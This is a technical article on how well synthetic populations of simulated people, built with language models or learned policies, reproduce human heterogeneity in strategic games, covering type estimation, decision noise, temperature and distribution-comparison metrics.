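# How well synthetic human populations reproduce real differences in strategic behavior

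## Why simulated partners must differ from one another as people do

A synthetic population is a set of simulated people, built from language models or learned policies, that stands in for a human group. Developers train and test AI agents on such populations before the agents deal with customers, negotiators or co-workers, because human volunteers are slow and costly to recruit. Social scientists use these populations as substitute subjects in experiments. Both groups assume that the simulated people behave enough like real ones. When one party's result depends on another's choice, matching average behavior is not enough, because real people differ. Some always cooperate, some cooperate only as long as others do, and some never cooperate. A simulation can match the average of such a group without containing anyone who resembles a real member, and an agent that trains on it can learn the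 wrong policy for dealing with strangers.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the study of choices that depend on one another in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as a situation in which at least one agent can do as well as possible only by anticipating how others will respond. A payoff is a number that expresses how highly a participant, or player, ranks an outcome. A strategy specifies what a player will do at every point where they might have to act, and a best response is the strategy with the highest payoff given what the others do. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, so that no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

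The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which police hold two suspects and offer each the same deal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, each suspect gets a payoff of 3 if both refuse to confess and 2 if both confess; a suspect who confesses alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each suspect does better by confessing, whether the other refuses (4 rather than 3) or confesses (2 rather than 0). The only equilibrium is therefore for both to confess, although both would prefer the outcome in which neither did.

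Other games have several equilibria. In the stag hunt, two players each choose between cooperating and a safe action. Suppose each gets 4 if both cooperate, a player who cooperates alone gets 0, and the safe action gives 3 regardless. Each player's best response is to match the other's choice, so both cooperating and both playing safe are equilibria. A player who expects the partner to cooperate with probability *p* earns 4*p* on average by cooperating, and should do so in a single round only if *p* is above three quarters. The value of *p* depends on the people one meets, not on the payoffs.

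People also depart from equilibrium in games that have only one. In a public goods game, players decide how much of their own money to put into a shared pot. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses a version in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round, and every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of them. Contributing a token therefore costs the player 0.6 tokens but returns 1.6 to the group as a whole. Players who care only about their own payoff give nothing, yet human groups typically start by contributing about half of what they have, and their contributions then decline slowly.

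### Strategic types and decision noise

An average contribution of about half does not show how much each player gives. A strategic type is a rule or preference that describes how one group of players chooses in a game. In the public goods game, a free rider contributes nothing, whatever others do, and a conditional cooperator contributes more when others contribute more. In other games, types differ in how many steps ahead players reason about one another's reasoning. Heterogeneity means lasting differences of this kind between players. Decision noise means a player's random departures from their own rule, such as when they make a mistake, lose attention or hardly care which option they take.

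Differences between people and randomness in each person's decisions can produce the same totals. Apesteguia and Ballester (2022), in *A measure of behavioral heterogeneity*, give an example with two options, x and y, and three populations. In the first, everyone picks x with probability 5/8. In the second, five eighths of the people always pick x and the rest always pick y. The third combines both kinds of variation, with a third of its members picking x with probability 3/8 and two thirds with probability 3/4. In all three populations, x receives five eighths of the choices, and the chance that two randomly drawn people choose differently, which is the paper's proposed measure of variation, is 15/32. Apesteguia and Ballester then split this measure into variation within persons and variation between persons. All of it is within persons in the first population and between persons in the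 second. Researchers cannot recover this split from a survey in which each person answers only once.

Experimental economists have found that ignoring differences between players leads to mistakes. *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias* (Wilcox, 2006) examines comparisons between reinforcement learning, in which players repeat what has paid off, and belief learning, in which players form expectations about opponents and respond to them. Fitting one set of parameters to players who differ can severely bias the comparison in favor of reinforcement learning. This might happen because someone who always cooperates will cooperate again after being rewarded, and a model that doesn't allow for fixed types will tend to treat that as an effect of the reward. *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality* (Golman, 2011) finds that, in models where players err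 at random, one noisy "representative" player cannot in general account for the choices of a mixed population.

Differences between types of people affect groups as well as pairs. Camerer and Fehr, in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, argue that a self-regarding minority can push a group into a noncooperative outcome if its behavior gives the other-regarding majority a reason to imitate it. Under different incentives, an other-regarding minority can produce a cooperative outcome. A simulation that leaves out an uncommon type may therefore mispredict how everyone else behaves.

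### How builders make simulated people and what they use them for

The easiest method is to prompt a general-purpose language model. The builder gives it the rules of the game, usually adds a persona (a description of the person it should play), and records its choice. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) describes a population built this way. Each simulated type combines levels of risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust, and the researchers weighted the types in each game to bring the simulated choices as close as possible to the human ones.

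A builder with enough data can instead fine-tune a language model on human choices by continuing its training on records of what people did in experiments. If those records show each choice without the same person's earlier choices, the model can learn only how common each choice is, not that people are consistent from one choice to the next.

Robotics and game-playing research mostly uses learned policies, which are rules that map each situation to an action. A program can learn a policy through trial and reward, known as reinforcement learning, or by imitating recorded human play. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a generative model on recorded play of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The recordings came from humans or simulated agents, and the model generated new partners. Each partner keeps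 one numerical code for its style or skill throughout an episode, so the differences between partners last.

An agent in development can learn what works by playing with simulated people, and developers can test a finished agent by scoring how well it does with them. Liang and colleagues did both. For testing, they built a simulated human by imitating held-out human play. They did not use it to score agents that had trained with a partner built by imitation, because such agents can exploit the simulated human without being any better with people. For the final comparison, they recruited 80 human players.

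Three standards apply to any synthetic population. Coverage is how much of the range of real human behavior it contains, including rare types. Fidelity is how closely its frequencies of behavior match those found in people. Out-of-sample prediction is its accuracy on games or people not used to build it.

A simulated population can leave out an entire strategy. In one Overcooked kitchen, players could make onion soup or tomato soup, but one of the simulated populations that Liang and colleagues tried had no partner who used tomatoes, and the generative model they trained on it never produced one either. Out-of-sample prediction guards against a different failure. As the economist Annie Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, a flexible model can fit quirks of the data in hand and do badly on new data, so the analyst must set some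 data aside for testing. This warning applies to the type weights in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, which the researchers chose game by game to fit human choices, so a close match in those games is partly a result of the fitting.

### Ten rounds with one partner

A small calculation shows what an agent loses when its partners have the right average cooperation rate but don't differ from one another as people do. The agent plays the stag hunt described above for ten rounds with one partner, and each player sees the other's choice after every round. The partner comes from one of two populations, both with an average cooperation rate of 60%. In population X, everyone cooperates with probability 0.6 in each round, regardless of what happened before. In population Y, 60% of people always cooperate and 40% never do.

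An agent that always plays safe earns 30. Suppose the agent instead cooperates in round one and then copies its partner's previous move. Against Y, it meets a cooperator six times in ten and earns 10 × 4 = 40. Otherwise it earns nothing in the first round and plays safe for the other nine, earning 9 × 3 = 27. Its average is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 27 = 34.8.

Against X, the same plan earns an average of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 in the first round. In each later round, the agent cooperates with probability 0.6, earning 2.4 on average, and plays safe with probability 0.4, earning 3. That averages 2.64 a round, or 23.76 over nine rounds. Adding the first round brings the total to about 26.2.

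| The agent's plan | Average total against X | Average total against Y |
|---|---|---|
| Always play safe | 30 | 30 |
| Always cooperate | 24 | 24 |
| Cooperate once, then copy the partner | 26.2 | 34.8 |
| Play safe once, then copy the partner | 26.8 | 35.4 |

Plans that ignore the partner earn the same against both populations. Only an agent that reacts to its partner can benefit from the difference, but reacting is a mistake against X, because a partner's last choice doesn't predict its next one and each attempt to cooperate loses 0.6 points on average. An agent trained on X therefore learns to play safe and not to test its partner, and when it later meets the people of Y, it misses out on an average of 4.8 points per game. Cooperating in the first round loses an average of 0.6 points against Y too, but with probability 0.6 the agent finds a partner with whom it can earn one extra point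 in each of the nine remaining rounds, an expected gain of 5.4 points.

Tests go wrong in the same way. A developer who compared the two agents on X would prefer the cautious one, which scores 30 against the other's 26.2, but it would be the wrong choice among the people of Y.

In the last row of the table, the agent watches for a round before committing, which does slightly better still against Y. This works because nobody in Y reacts to the agent. A conditional cooperator might well answer a safe opening with the safe action, and the agent would then lose the chance to cooperate.

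Training on X can also make an agent too trusting. If average cooperation is raised to 80% in both populations, cooperating with partners from X earns an average of 3.2 a round, more than the safe 3, so the agent learns to always cooperate and ignore its partner's moves. With one of the 20% in Y who never cooperate, it would earn nothing in ten rounds, while copying the partner's last move would have earned 27.

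Few real groups look like X or Y in pure form. If each person has a personal cooperation rate, with an average of 0.6 across people and a variance *V*, the agent that cooperates once and then copies its partner earns 26.16 + 36*V*. In X, *V* is zero. In Y it is 0.24, the largest value that an average of 0.6 allows. Copying earns more than playing safe when *V* passes about 0.107, where differences between people account for about 44% of all the variation in choices. An agent that gathered several rounds of evidence before changing its behavior could beat playing safe at a lower share. The builder therefore needs to estimate how much human variation comes from differences between people and how much from decision noise, which cannot be worked out from average cooperation.

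Language models make it easy to build something like X by accident. In a June 2026 working draft, Teo raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, on Qwen 2.5 models, which are small and now old. The choices spread out around a single typical answer without forming further clusters. Pooling differently configured models raised a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 in people, though X and Y also have matching spreads.

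Agents running on newer models also behave much alike. In *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026), 540 agents drew on a shared stock, and each then said how much it would take at every level of the others' withdrawals. One cooperative type accounted for 92% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 95% of those on Amazon Nova Pro and 100% of those on Llama 4 Maverick. None of the agents were free riders, compared with about 30% of people in a comparable human experiment. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the human experiment used a different game, the agents had no distinct personas, and a design flaw meant that one agent's withdrawals never affected another's result, so there was nothing to free-ride on.

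According to *Social Physics* (2026), the central question about such populations is whether their output follows real human distributions or merely sounds plausible. Two choices from each person would be enough to distinguish X from Y, because 48% of the people in X would switch between one round and the next, and nobody in Y would. Actual experiments are harder to interpret because people have leanings but also waver, they react to their partners, and the experimenter sees only a short series of choices from each. This makes it hard for a builder to know which population resembles people.

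## How strategic types are estimated from experimental choices

Experimenters can't observe a strategic type directly, because several different rules, each followed with occasional mistakes, could have produced the same choices. Economists therefore fit a finite mixture model, which treats the data as coming from a few types and estimates each type's share. *Strategy Estimation in R* (2020) traces this approach in experimental economics to work by Stahl and Wilson in 1994 and 1995. The builder of a synthetic population can compare it with the estimated types and their shares.

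### From choices to shares

The analyst starts by listing candidate types and working out what each would do in every situation a player faced. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two candidates might be tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, and always-defect, which never cooperates. Suppose a player whose partner defects in every round cooperates once and then defects three times. Tit-for-tat matches all four choices, while always-defect matches only the last three.

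If people never slipped, that one cooperative move would rule out always-defect. The model therefore includes an error rate ε, the probability that a player departs from their own rule in any one choice. When *m* of a player's *n* choices match what a type would do, the likelihood of those choices under that type is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × εⁿ⁻ᵐ

With ε at 0.1, the likelihood is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 under tit-for-tat and 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 under always-defect.

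Since the analyst doesn't know the player's type, the next step is to weight each likelihood by the type's share of the population and add up the results. Write πₖ for the share of type *k* and Lᵢₖ for the likelihood of player *i*'s choices under that type. The log-likelihood of the whole data set is then

Σᵢ ln( Σₖ πₖ Lᵢₖ )

A computer searches for the shares and the error rate that make this number as large as possible, with the shares adding up to one. Bayes' rule then gives each player's posterior, the probability that player *i* belongs to type *k* given what the player did:

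πₖ Lᵢₖ / Σⱼ πⱼ Lᵢⱼ

Suppose the estimated shares are 0.3 for tit-for-tat and 0.7 for always-defect. The player above then has a posterior probability of tit-for-tat of (0.3 × 0.6561) / (0.3 × 0.6561 + 0.7 × 0.0729), or about 0.79. Only the opening move helps distinguish the types, because defection is the predicted choice under both types in the other three rounds. Cooperation in round one is nine times as likely under tit-for-tat, which raises the odds of tit-for-tat from 3 to 7 to 27 to 7. If the player did the same against a second such partner, the odds would rise to 243 to 7 and the posterior to 0.97.

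Counting players by their best-fitting type gives slightly wrong shares. Suppose ten players meet the same defecting partner, four play as above, and six defect throughout. With the error rate held at 0.1, the best-fitting share for tit-for-tat is 37.5%, not the 40% that counting gives. Some of those who opened with cooperation were probably defectors making a mistake, and because defectors are in the majority, they make more mistakes than the tit-for-tat players do.

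### Strategies in repeated games

A strategy for a repeated game prescribes a move after every possible history, so a finite number of choices cannot distinguish between all of the infinitely many strategies. In *Evolution of Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) therefore considered only six strategies that had been important in theoretical work. Three were tit-for-tat, always-defect and always-cooperate. The fourth, "grim", cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for good. The fifth punishes for two rounds and then returns to cooperation, and the sixth, "win-stay-lose-shift", cooperates when both players made the same choice in the previous round. They assumed that each player kept one strategy from game to game, and they used only games that began late in a session, when behavior was more likely to have settled. Economists call this procedure the strategy frequency estimation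 method.

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) applied this method to 384 people. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Besides their theoretical purpose, these reversals helped with estimation, because two people who always cooperate with each other never show how they would respond to a defection unless one happens by accident. The experimenters also recorded each player's intended move, so they could separate the imposed errors from the players' own.

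The researchers began with candidate strategies from the theoretical literature, then asked the players to describe what they had done. Many said they had given a partner the benefit of the doubt after a first defection. Of the listed strategies, only always-cooperate did this. The researchers added more tolerant strategies, such as defecting only after two defections in a row, and others designed to exploit tolerance. Of the final 20 candidates, 11 had a share distinguishable from zero in at least one version of the payoffs, and the main estimates use those 11.

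Fudenberg and colleagues model decision noise with a parameter γ, where the probability of an error in each choice is 1/(1 + e^(1/γ)). They estimate γ at 0.43 to 0.50 in the main treatments, which means that people departed from their own strategy in about 9% to 12% of choices.

### Asking for the whole rule

An experimenter can also ask players for their rules. Under the strategy method, each player states a choice for every possible action of the others, and the experimenter then carries out the choice that applies. In a public goods game where each player has 20 tokens, players can fill in a table showing how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the rest of the group, from 0 to 20. A free rider enters zero everywhere, while a conditional cooperator enters larger contributions as the others' average rises.

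The table distinguishes people who make the same choice in ordinary play for different reasons. Someone who contributes nothing in a single round may be a free rider, or may be a conditional cooperator who expects the others to contribute nothing. Only the conditional cooperator's table shows contributions that rise with those of the others.

The strategy method is hard to use when a complete strategy has many entries. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a strategy based on the previous round needs five entries, an opening move and a reply to each of four outcomes, which gives 32 possible strategies. A strategy based on the previous two rounds needs 21 entries, which gives more than two million. Fudenberg and colleagues decided against the strategy method because a one-round memory was too restrictive and a two-round memory produced too many strategies to present. Asking people for a complete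 rule may also lead them to make up one they would not have used in play.

Developers can put the same questions to simulated people, as Downes and colleagues did with their 540 agents, but they need to keep each simulated person's answers together. In the June 2026 draft, Teo told Qwen 2.5 models the others' average contribution, which ranged from 0 to 20 tokens in steps of two, and collected twenty replies at each step. The 32-billion-parameter model's replies rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, depending on the temperature, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 that Teo gives for human conditional cooperators. But Teo fitted a single slope to all 220 replies, and a slope of 0.5 could come from a population in which everyone matches half of what others give, or from one in which half the members match it fully and the rest give nothing.

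### What can distort the shares

A mixture model can only find types that the analyst lists. Fudenberg and colleagues re-estimated Dal Bó and Fréchette's data with a longer list, and in one treatment the share of always-cooperate fell from 30% to zero and that of grim from 27% to 4%. Much of the difference went to strategies missing from the first list, such as one that punishes each defection for two rounds. The two analyses also used somewhat different sets of games, so the longer list may not account for all of the change. Romero and Rosokha (2017) warn that the usual approach may overlook features of strategies that depend on more than the previous round.

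Breitmoser disputes that players follow several fixed rules. Breitmoser re-analyzed four experiments and found that most players used a single strategy, Semi-Grim, when it was an equilibrium. A player using Semi-Grim chooses at random, and is most likely to cooperate after both players cooperated, least likely after both defected, and equally likely whichever player defected alone. If Breitmoser is right, some of what other analysts report as a mixture of types is randomness within one type, and anyone who built a synthetic population from the estimated mixture would add differences between people that don't exist. Fudenberg and colleagues found some evidence against this kind of interpretation in their own noisy games. When they allowed for strategies that forgive at random, most of the tolerance they had observed still came from strategies with a longer memory.

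Adding a type never worsens the fit, so analysts need a rule for when to stop, and common rules can give different answers. A type whose behavior the analyst has fixed in advance adds one parameter, its share of the population. Under the Akaike information criterion, analysts keep the type if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. The Bayesian information criterion requires a rise of more than half the natural logarithm of the sample size, which is 2.3 for 100 players. With 100 players, analysts would therefore keep a type that raised the log-likelihood by 2 under the Akaike criterion but drop it under the Bayesian one. Rare types are the most likely to be dropped because they explain few players' choices, and a benchmark without them cannot show whether a synthetic population includes them.

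Bland (2020), in *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method*, compared 60 plausible specifications, including some in which players differ in how often they make mistakes. The selected specification had six strategies, each with its own distribution of error rates. A simulated population tuned to the standard assumption of one error rate for everyone would leave out these differences.

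Even a correct list of candidate types is of little use if the types behave alike in the games people play. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2 or another person. Five of the six candidate strategies cooperate until someone defects, so only rounds after a defection help to tell those five apart. Such rounds made up 46.5% of the total when people played the model without chatting, but about 16% when they could chat with it. In the treatment with chat before every round, the estimated share of always-cooperate was 40% (standard error 12 points), and three other strategies had estimated shares of 12% to 21% (standard errors 11 to 16 points).

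The same difficulty affects estimates for AI systems. Anwar and Georgalos classified GPT-5.2 as 90% tit-for-tat without chat, but as 47% tit-for-tat and 43% grim when players chatted once before each game. Every opponent was still a fresh copy of one model. They attribute the shift to the histories the model faced, but the model had also read different conversations, so its behavior may have changed as well. Either way, builders comparing a simulated population's estimated types with people's should have both play against the same partners.

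Small samples also make the estimated shares less precise. In the ten-player example above, the standard error of the tit-for-tat share is about 19 percentage points, and with a hundred players it would be about 6. Analysts usually estimate the standard error by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw players at random with replacement, re-estimate the shares each time and see how much they vary. In the treatment where grim fell from 27% to 4%, Dal Bó and Fréchette had reported a standard error of 20 points for grim's share, so a synthetic population with no grim players would have been hard to fault on that evidence.

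### Testing the estimator on players of known type

Analysts can test an estimation procedure on simulated players whose types are known. Fudenberg and colleagues assigned strategies to three groups of 20 computer players, in proportions like those they had estimated for people. Each group played four games of 5, 11, 8 and 9 rounds, with one move in eight reversed, and the researchers then estimated the shares as if they didn't know them. No estimate was off by more than 4 percentage points. The simulations also indicated that the method finds strategies with shares of 5% or more but may miss rarer ones.

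This test was easier than estimating strategies from people's choices, because the computer players departed from their strategies only when the software reversed their moves. The estimated γ was 0.05 or less, which means practically no errors of intention. A fairer test would have the simulated players depart from their strategies as often as people do.

The check is more revealing when the simulated population contains a type that is missing from the analyst's list. Fudenberg and colleagues tried this with "generous" tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection at random. The estimator classified these players as using a strategy that defects only after three defections in a row, and the analyst could not have detected the error from the estimated shares. The two strategies can produce similar records against people, but an agent that had learned to expect no punishment for two defections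 in a row would do badly against a generous tit-for-tat player who happened not to forgive.

### Lasting differences or coin flips

Before estimating any types, a builder can check whether players differ at all. Suppose everyone cooperates with the same probability *p*, independently in each of *n* rounds. Individual cooperation rates will still vary by luck, with a standard deviation of

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

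If every player independently makes a given choice with probability *p* = 0.6 in each of ten rounds, luck alone gives their observed choice rates a standard deviation of about 0.155. A wider spread suggests lasting differences between players. With 50 players, luck alone would produce an observed standard deviation above 0.18 only about one time in twenty.

The excess also gives an estimate of how large the differences are. If *s* is the observed standard deviation of individual rates, the variance of the underlying personal rates is approximately

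*V* = ( *n s*² − *p*(1 − *p*) ) / (*n* − 1)

An observed standard deviation of 0.30 over ten rounds gives a *V* of about 0.073, so differences between people account for 31% of the variation in choices. In the ten-round stag hunt described earlier, cooperating once and then copying the partner did better than playing safe only once *V* reached about 0.107, which corresponds to an observed standard deviation of about 0.35. An agent facing a group with a standard deviation of 0.30 would therefore do better to play safe, even though the group is clearly mixed.

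The formula assumes that rounds are independent, and in most games they aren't. Identical tit-for-tat players will have very different cooperation rates if some meet cooperators and others meet defectors. The experimenter can avoid this by giving everyone the same scripted partner, or by counting only the first move against each new partner. First moves are not perfectly independent either. In the main treatments of Fudenberg and colleagues, people opened with cooperation 72% of the time if their previous partner had, and 65% if not. Players with different rules can also have equal cooperation rates, so a narrow spread doesn't prove that everyone follows the same rule.

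### Why a higher temperature does not create types

A language model assigns a score *z* to each possible next piece of text and picks one with a probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If the odds of cooperating rather than defecting are 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they are the square root of that, 3 to 1, at a temperature of 2. The higher temperature raises the defection rate from 10% to 25%, but every copy of the model with the same prompt still has the same odds, so the variance between copies in the probability of defecting remains zero.

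Temperature plays the same role here as γ in the formula of Fudenberg and colleagues. Raising it increases the error rate but doesn't change the shares of the types. Sometimes it adds little noise. When Teo had the Qwen models play a guessing game in which the player closest to two thirds of the average guess wins, the 32-billion-parameter model answered 44.44 at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.3.

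Games with several rounds can hide this. Each copy reads its own earlier moves, so one that happens to cooperate at the start may keep cooperating, and cooperation rates can then vary more across copies than coin flips would. Restarting the game shows whether the differences last. In a human group with the spread of 0.30 calculated above, the correlation between people's cooperation rates in two separate sets of ten rounds would be about 0.81. Among restarted copies with identical prompts and partners, it would be zero.

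## How to measure coverage and fidelity

After estimating the share of each type in a human group and a simulated one, a builder needs to measure how far apart the shares are. Different measures can rank the same simulated populations in opposite orders. Suppose 60% of a human group always cooperate, 35% play tit-for-tat and 5% always defect. Simulated population A is 63% always-cooperate and 37% tit-for-tat, while population B is 34% always-cooperate, 33% tit-for-tat and 33% always-defect. A's shares are much closer to the human ones, but B would rank higher on a measure that counts how many of the human types are present, because A has no defectors.

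### Comparing shares

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If *p*ₖ is the share of type *k* among people and *q*ₖ its share in the simulated population, then

TV = ½ Σₖ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

For A this is half of 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.05, or 0.05. For B it is 0.28. The number is the fraction of the simulated population that would have to change type to match people exactly. It also limits how far an agent's average score against the simulated population can be from its average against people. If each simulated type behaves like its human counterpart and scores run from 0 to 40, the difference for A is at most 0.05 × 40 = 2 points. But the number doesn't show whether a type is missing, because a population with shares of 65%, 30% and 5% is also 0.05 away from people and, unlike A, contains all three types.

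Kullback-Leibler divergence uses ratios of shares instead of differences:

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σₖ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ)

The divergence measures how much less probable people's behavior is under the simulated shares than under their own, in logarithmic units called nats. If the simulated population lacks a type found among people, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. The divergence is therefore infinite from people to A and about 0.27 nats from people to B.

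The order of the two arguments in the Kullback-Leibler divergence determines whether A or B scores better, so a reported value is incomplete without its direction. The divergence from A to people is only 0.05 nats, compared with 0.41 from B to people, because in this direction the sum includes only the types that the simulated population has and therefore omits the one that A lacks.

A small change in A can also make the infinite value finite. If one in a thousand members of A were a defector instead of a tit-for-tat player, the divergence from people would drop to about 0.15 nats, and A would again look better than B. Analysts often add a small amount to every share to avoid zeros, but the result then depends on how much they add. Others use Jensen-Shannon divergence, which also favors A. It averages the divergences of the two distributions from an even blend of both, so it is never infinite.

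| Measure | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence, people to population | infinite | 0.27 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence, population to people | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Share of people whose type is present | 95% | 100% |

### Choices that have an order

Unlike types, contributions to a shared pot have a natural order, which the measures above ignore. Suppose half of a human group contributes nothing and half contributes 10 tokens, while every simulated player contributes 5. The total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because no simulated player contributes the same amount as any person. It is also 1 if half the people contribute 4 tokens and half contribute 6, although the simulation is then nearly right.

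Two common measures use the order of the contribution amounts. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people who contribute *x* tokens or fewer, and *G*(*x*) the same share for the simulated players. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between *F* and *G* at any *x*. For whole numbers of tokens, Wasserstein distance is the sum of the gaps over all *x*. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) describes Wasserstein distance as the effort of turning one distribution into the other, which depends on how much probability has to move and how far.

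The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is 0.5 in both of the cases above, so it cannot distinguish a population that replaces two opposite types with their average from one that is off by a single token. Wasserstein distance is 5 tokens for the first population and 1 for the second. But it can be the same for a small error in many players as for a large error in a few. If 5% of people contribute nothing and the rest contribute 10, a population in which everyone contributes 10 is half a token away from the real one, and so is a population that includes the free riders but in which half of all players give one token too many.

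In the June 2026 draft on Qwen 2.5 models, Teo used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to compare the models' contributions in the public goods game with those of a human group in St. Gallen. The statistic was between 0.40 and 0.52 for all model sizes. This means that at the contribution level where the two distributions differed most, the share of players contributing that amount or less was off by 40 to 52 percentage points.

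A single distance between the human and synthetic distributions doesn't show how they differ, so it helps to also report the gaps in their means and standard deviations. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) did this for language models that stood in for people in experiments on business operations. In one experiment, most of the distance came from too little spread, not from a wrong average. The models could also reproduce the direction of an experiment's effect without reproducing the distribution of human responses.

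### The commonest answer always wins

If simulated players are scored by how common their answers are among people, the best score goes to a population with no variety, in which every player gives the most common human answer. Suppose three possible answers have human shares of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. A model that always gives the most common answer scores 0.60. Real people score 0.60² + 0.35² + 0.05² = 0.485, because some of them give the less common answers. A population with A's shares scores about 0.51, also more than real people, and one with B's shares scores 0.34.

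In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a pairwise version of this score. They had two OpenAI chatbots play classic economic games, 30 times in each role, and compared them with records of 88,595 people. In each round, they drew one choice from the chatbot and one from the human data, and counted the more common choice among people as the win. GPT-4 won 45.2% of the rounds, tied 23.5% and lost 31.3%. When they matched people against people, each side won 39.5%. By this measure, GPT-4's choices were more typical of people than a random person's choices, while GPT-3.5 Turbo won only 30.0% of its rounds and lost 45.3%.

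GPT-4 never lost a round of the ultimatum game, even though it reproduced what only about a third of people do. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split; if they reject it, neither gets anything. GPT-4 proposed an equal split every time, winning 66.1% of the rounds and tying the other 33.9%. Ties usually meant that the person had made the same offer, so the share of ties gives a rough estimate of how many people GPT-4 matched.

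Mei and colleagues point out in a footnote that a model that always makes the most common human choice can only win or tie. Liang repeats the warning and adds that real mimicry may also require reproducing the differences between people. Mei and colleagues didn't expect the spreads of answers to match, because they were comparing repeated answers from one chatbot with single answers from many people. The test suits the question of whether a chatbot could pass for one person, but a high score is not evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for a population.

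Some of the same researchers later added a measure of the whole distribution in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which tested models available in July 2024. Llama 3.1 405B won 46.4% of its pairwise rounds, the most of the five main models, but its Wasserstein distance from people was 22.3, compared with 4.5 for Mistral Large 2. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was closest to people on this measure, probably because its choices were more varied, although its family had lost the pairwise test. These models are old, but the flaw comes from how the score is calculated, so it applies equally to any newer model.

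### Combinations of behavior across games

A simulated population can match the human distribution of choices in each game even if none of its members behaves like a person. Suppose half of a human group cooperates in each of two games, and the same people cooperate both times. In the simulated population, each member decides by coin toss in each game. Cooperation is 50% everywhere, so a distance calculated separately for each game is zero. But half of the people cooperate in both games and half in neither, while the simulated population is split evenly among all four combinations of choices. The total variation distance between the two distributions of combinations is 0.5. An agent trained on this simulated population would learn to ignore a partner's past conduct, like the agent trained on population X in the ten-round stag hunt.

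Evidence from surveys suggests this happens in practice. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological scales in 252 ways, varying the model (from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini), its settings and the information it received about each person. Setups that did well on one criterion, such as reproducing the distribution of answers, often did badly on another, such as reproducing the correlation between the two scales. A builder who chose a setup for its distributions alone could therefore get the wrong combinations of answers.

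To check combinations of choices across games, the builder must have each simulated person play every game. Xie and colleagues collected 50 independent replies per game, so the analyst can't group them by player. Even with linked results, the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten games with two options each have 1,024 possible combinations, more than many experiments have participants, so the analyst can't estimate the share of each.

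A method for evaluating image generators can also be used to compare simulated players with people. Each player, human or simulated, is treated as a point in space, with one coordinate for behavior in each game. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) draws a sphere around each real point, extending to its *k*th nearest real neighbor. Together the spheres approximate the support of the real data, which is the region where real cases occur. Precision is the share of simulated players who fall inside at least one human sphere. Recall is the share of people who fall inside at least one sphere drawn in the same way around the simulated players.

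Recall has a defect that matters for simulated people. An eccentric simulated player, far from all the others, gets an enormous sphere and may count as covering many people it doesn't resemble. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, therefore draw spheres only around the real points and define two measures:

- Coverage is the share of people whose sphere contains at least one simulated player.
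- Density is the average number of human spheres that contain a given simulated player, divided by *k*.

Density is higher when simulated players fall in regions crowded with real people, and it can exceed 1. When Naeem and colleagues added strange images to two sets of generated pictures, recall rose by more than 11% in one set and more than 15% in the other, while coverage rose by less than 2%. They also simulated data with ten clusters and gradually moved the generated points into one of them. Coverage fell steadily, but recall barely changed until that cluster held 90% of the generated points.

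Even a perfect population has an expected coverage below 1, because by luck some spheres contain no simulated player. For *N* people and *M* simulated players from the same distribution, Naeem and colleagues derive an expected coverage of

1 − [(*N* − 1) … (*N* − *k*)] / [(*M* + *N* − 1) … (*M* + *N* − *k*)]

If simulated players and people have the same distribution of behavior, expected coverage is 0.969 with *k* = 5 and large samples of equal size. With 1,000 people and only 100 simulated players, it is about 0.38, so a builder who saw 0.38 might wrongly conclude that most human behavior was missing.

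Coverage in this sense is still a share of people, so a rare type affects it only in proportion to its size. In the three-type example, A covers 95% of people, but that figure doesn't show that the missing 5% are all the defectors. Coverage also stayed at 1 in a test in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023), even though the generated data became much more varied. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran simple checks on six pairs of such measures, and every measure failed many of them. None reliably detected a large difference in one dimension when many others were identical. A builder could therefore miss a large error in one game if the simulated population matches people in nineteen others, which is a reason to calculate the distance in each game as well. Räisä and colleagues advise using these measures only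 to compare populations, not to declare one good or bad.

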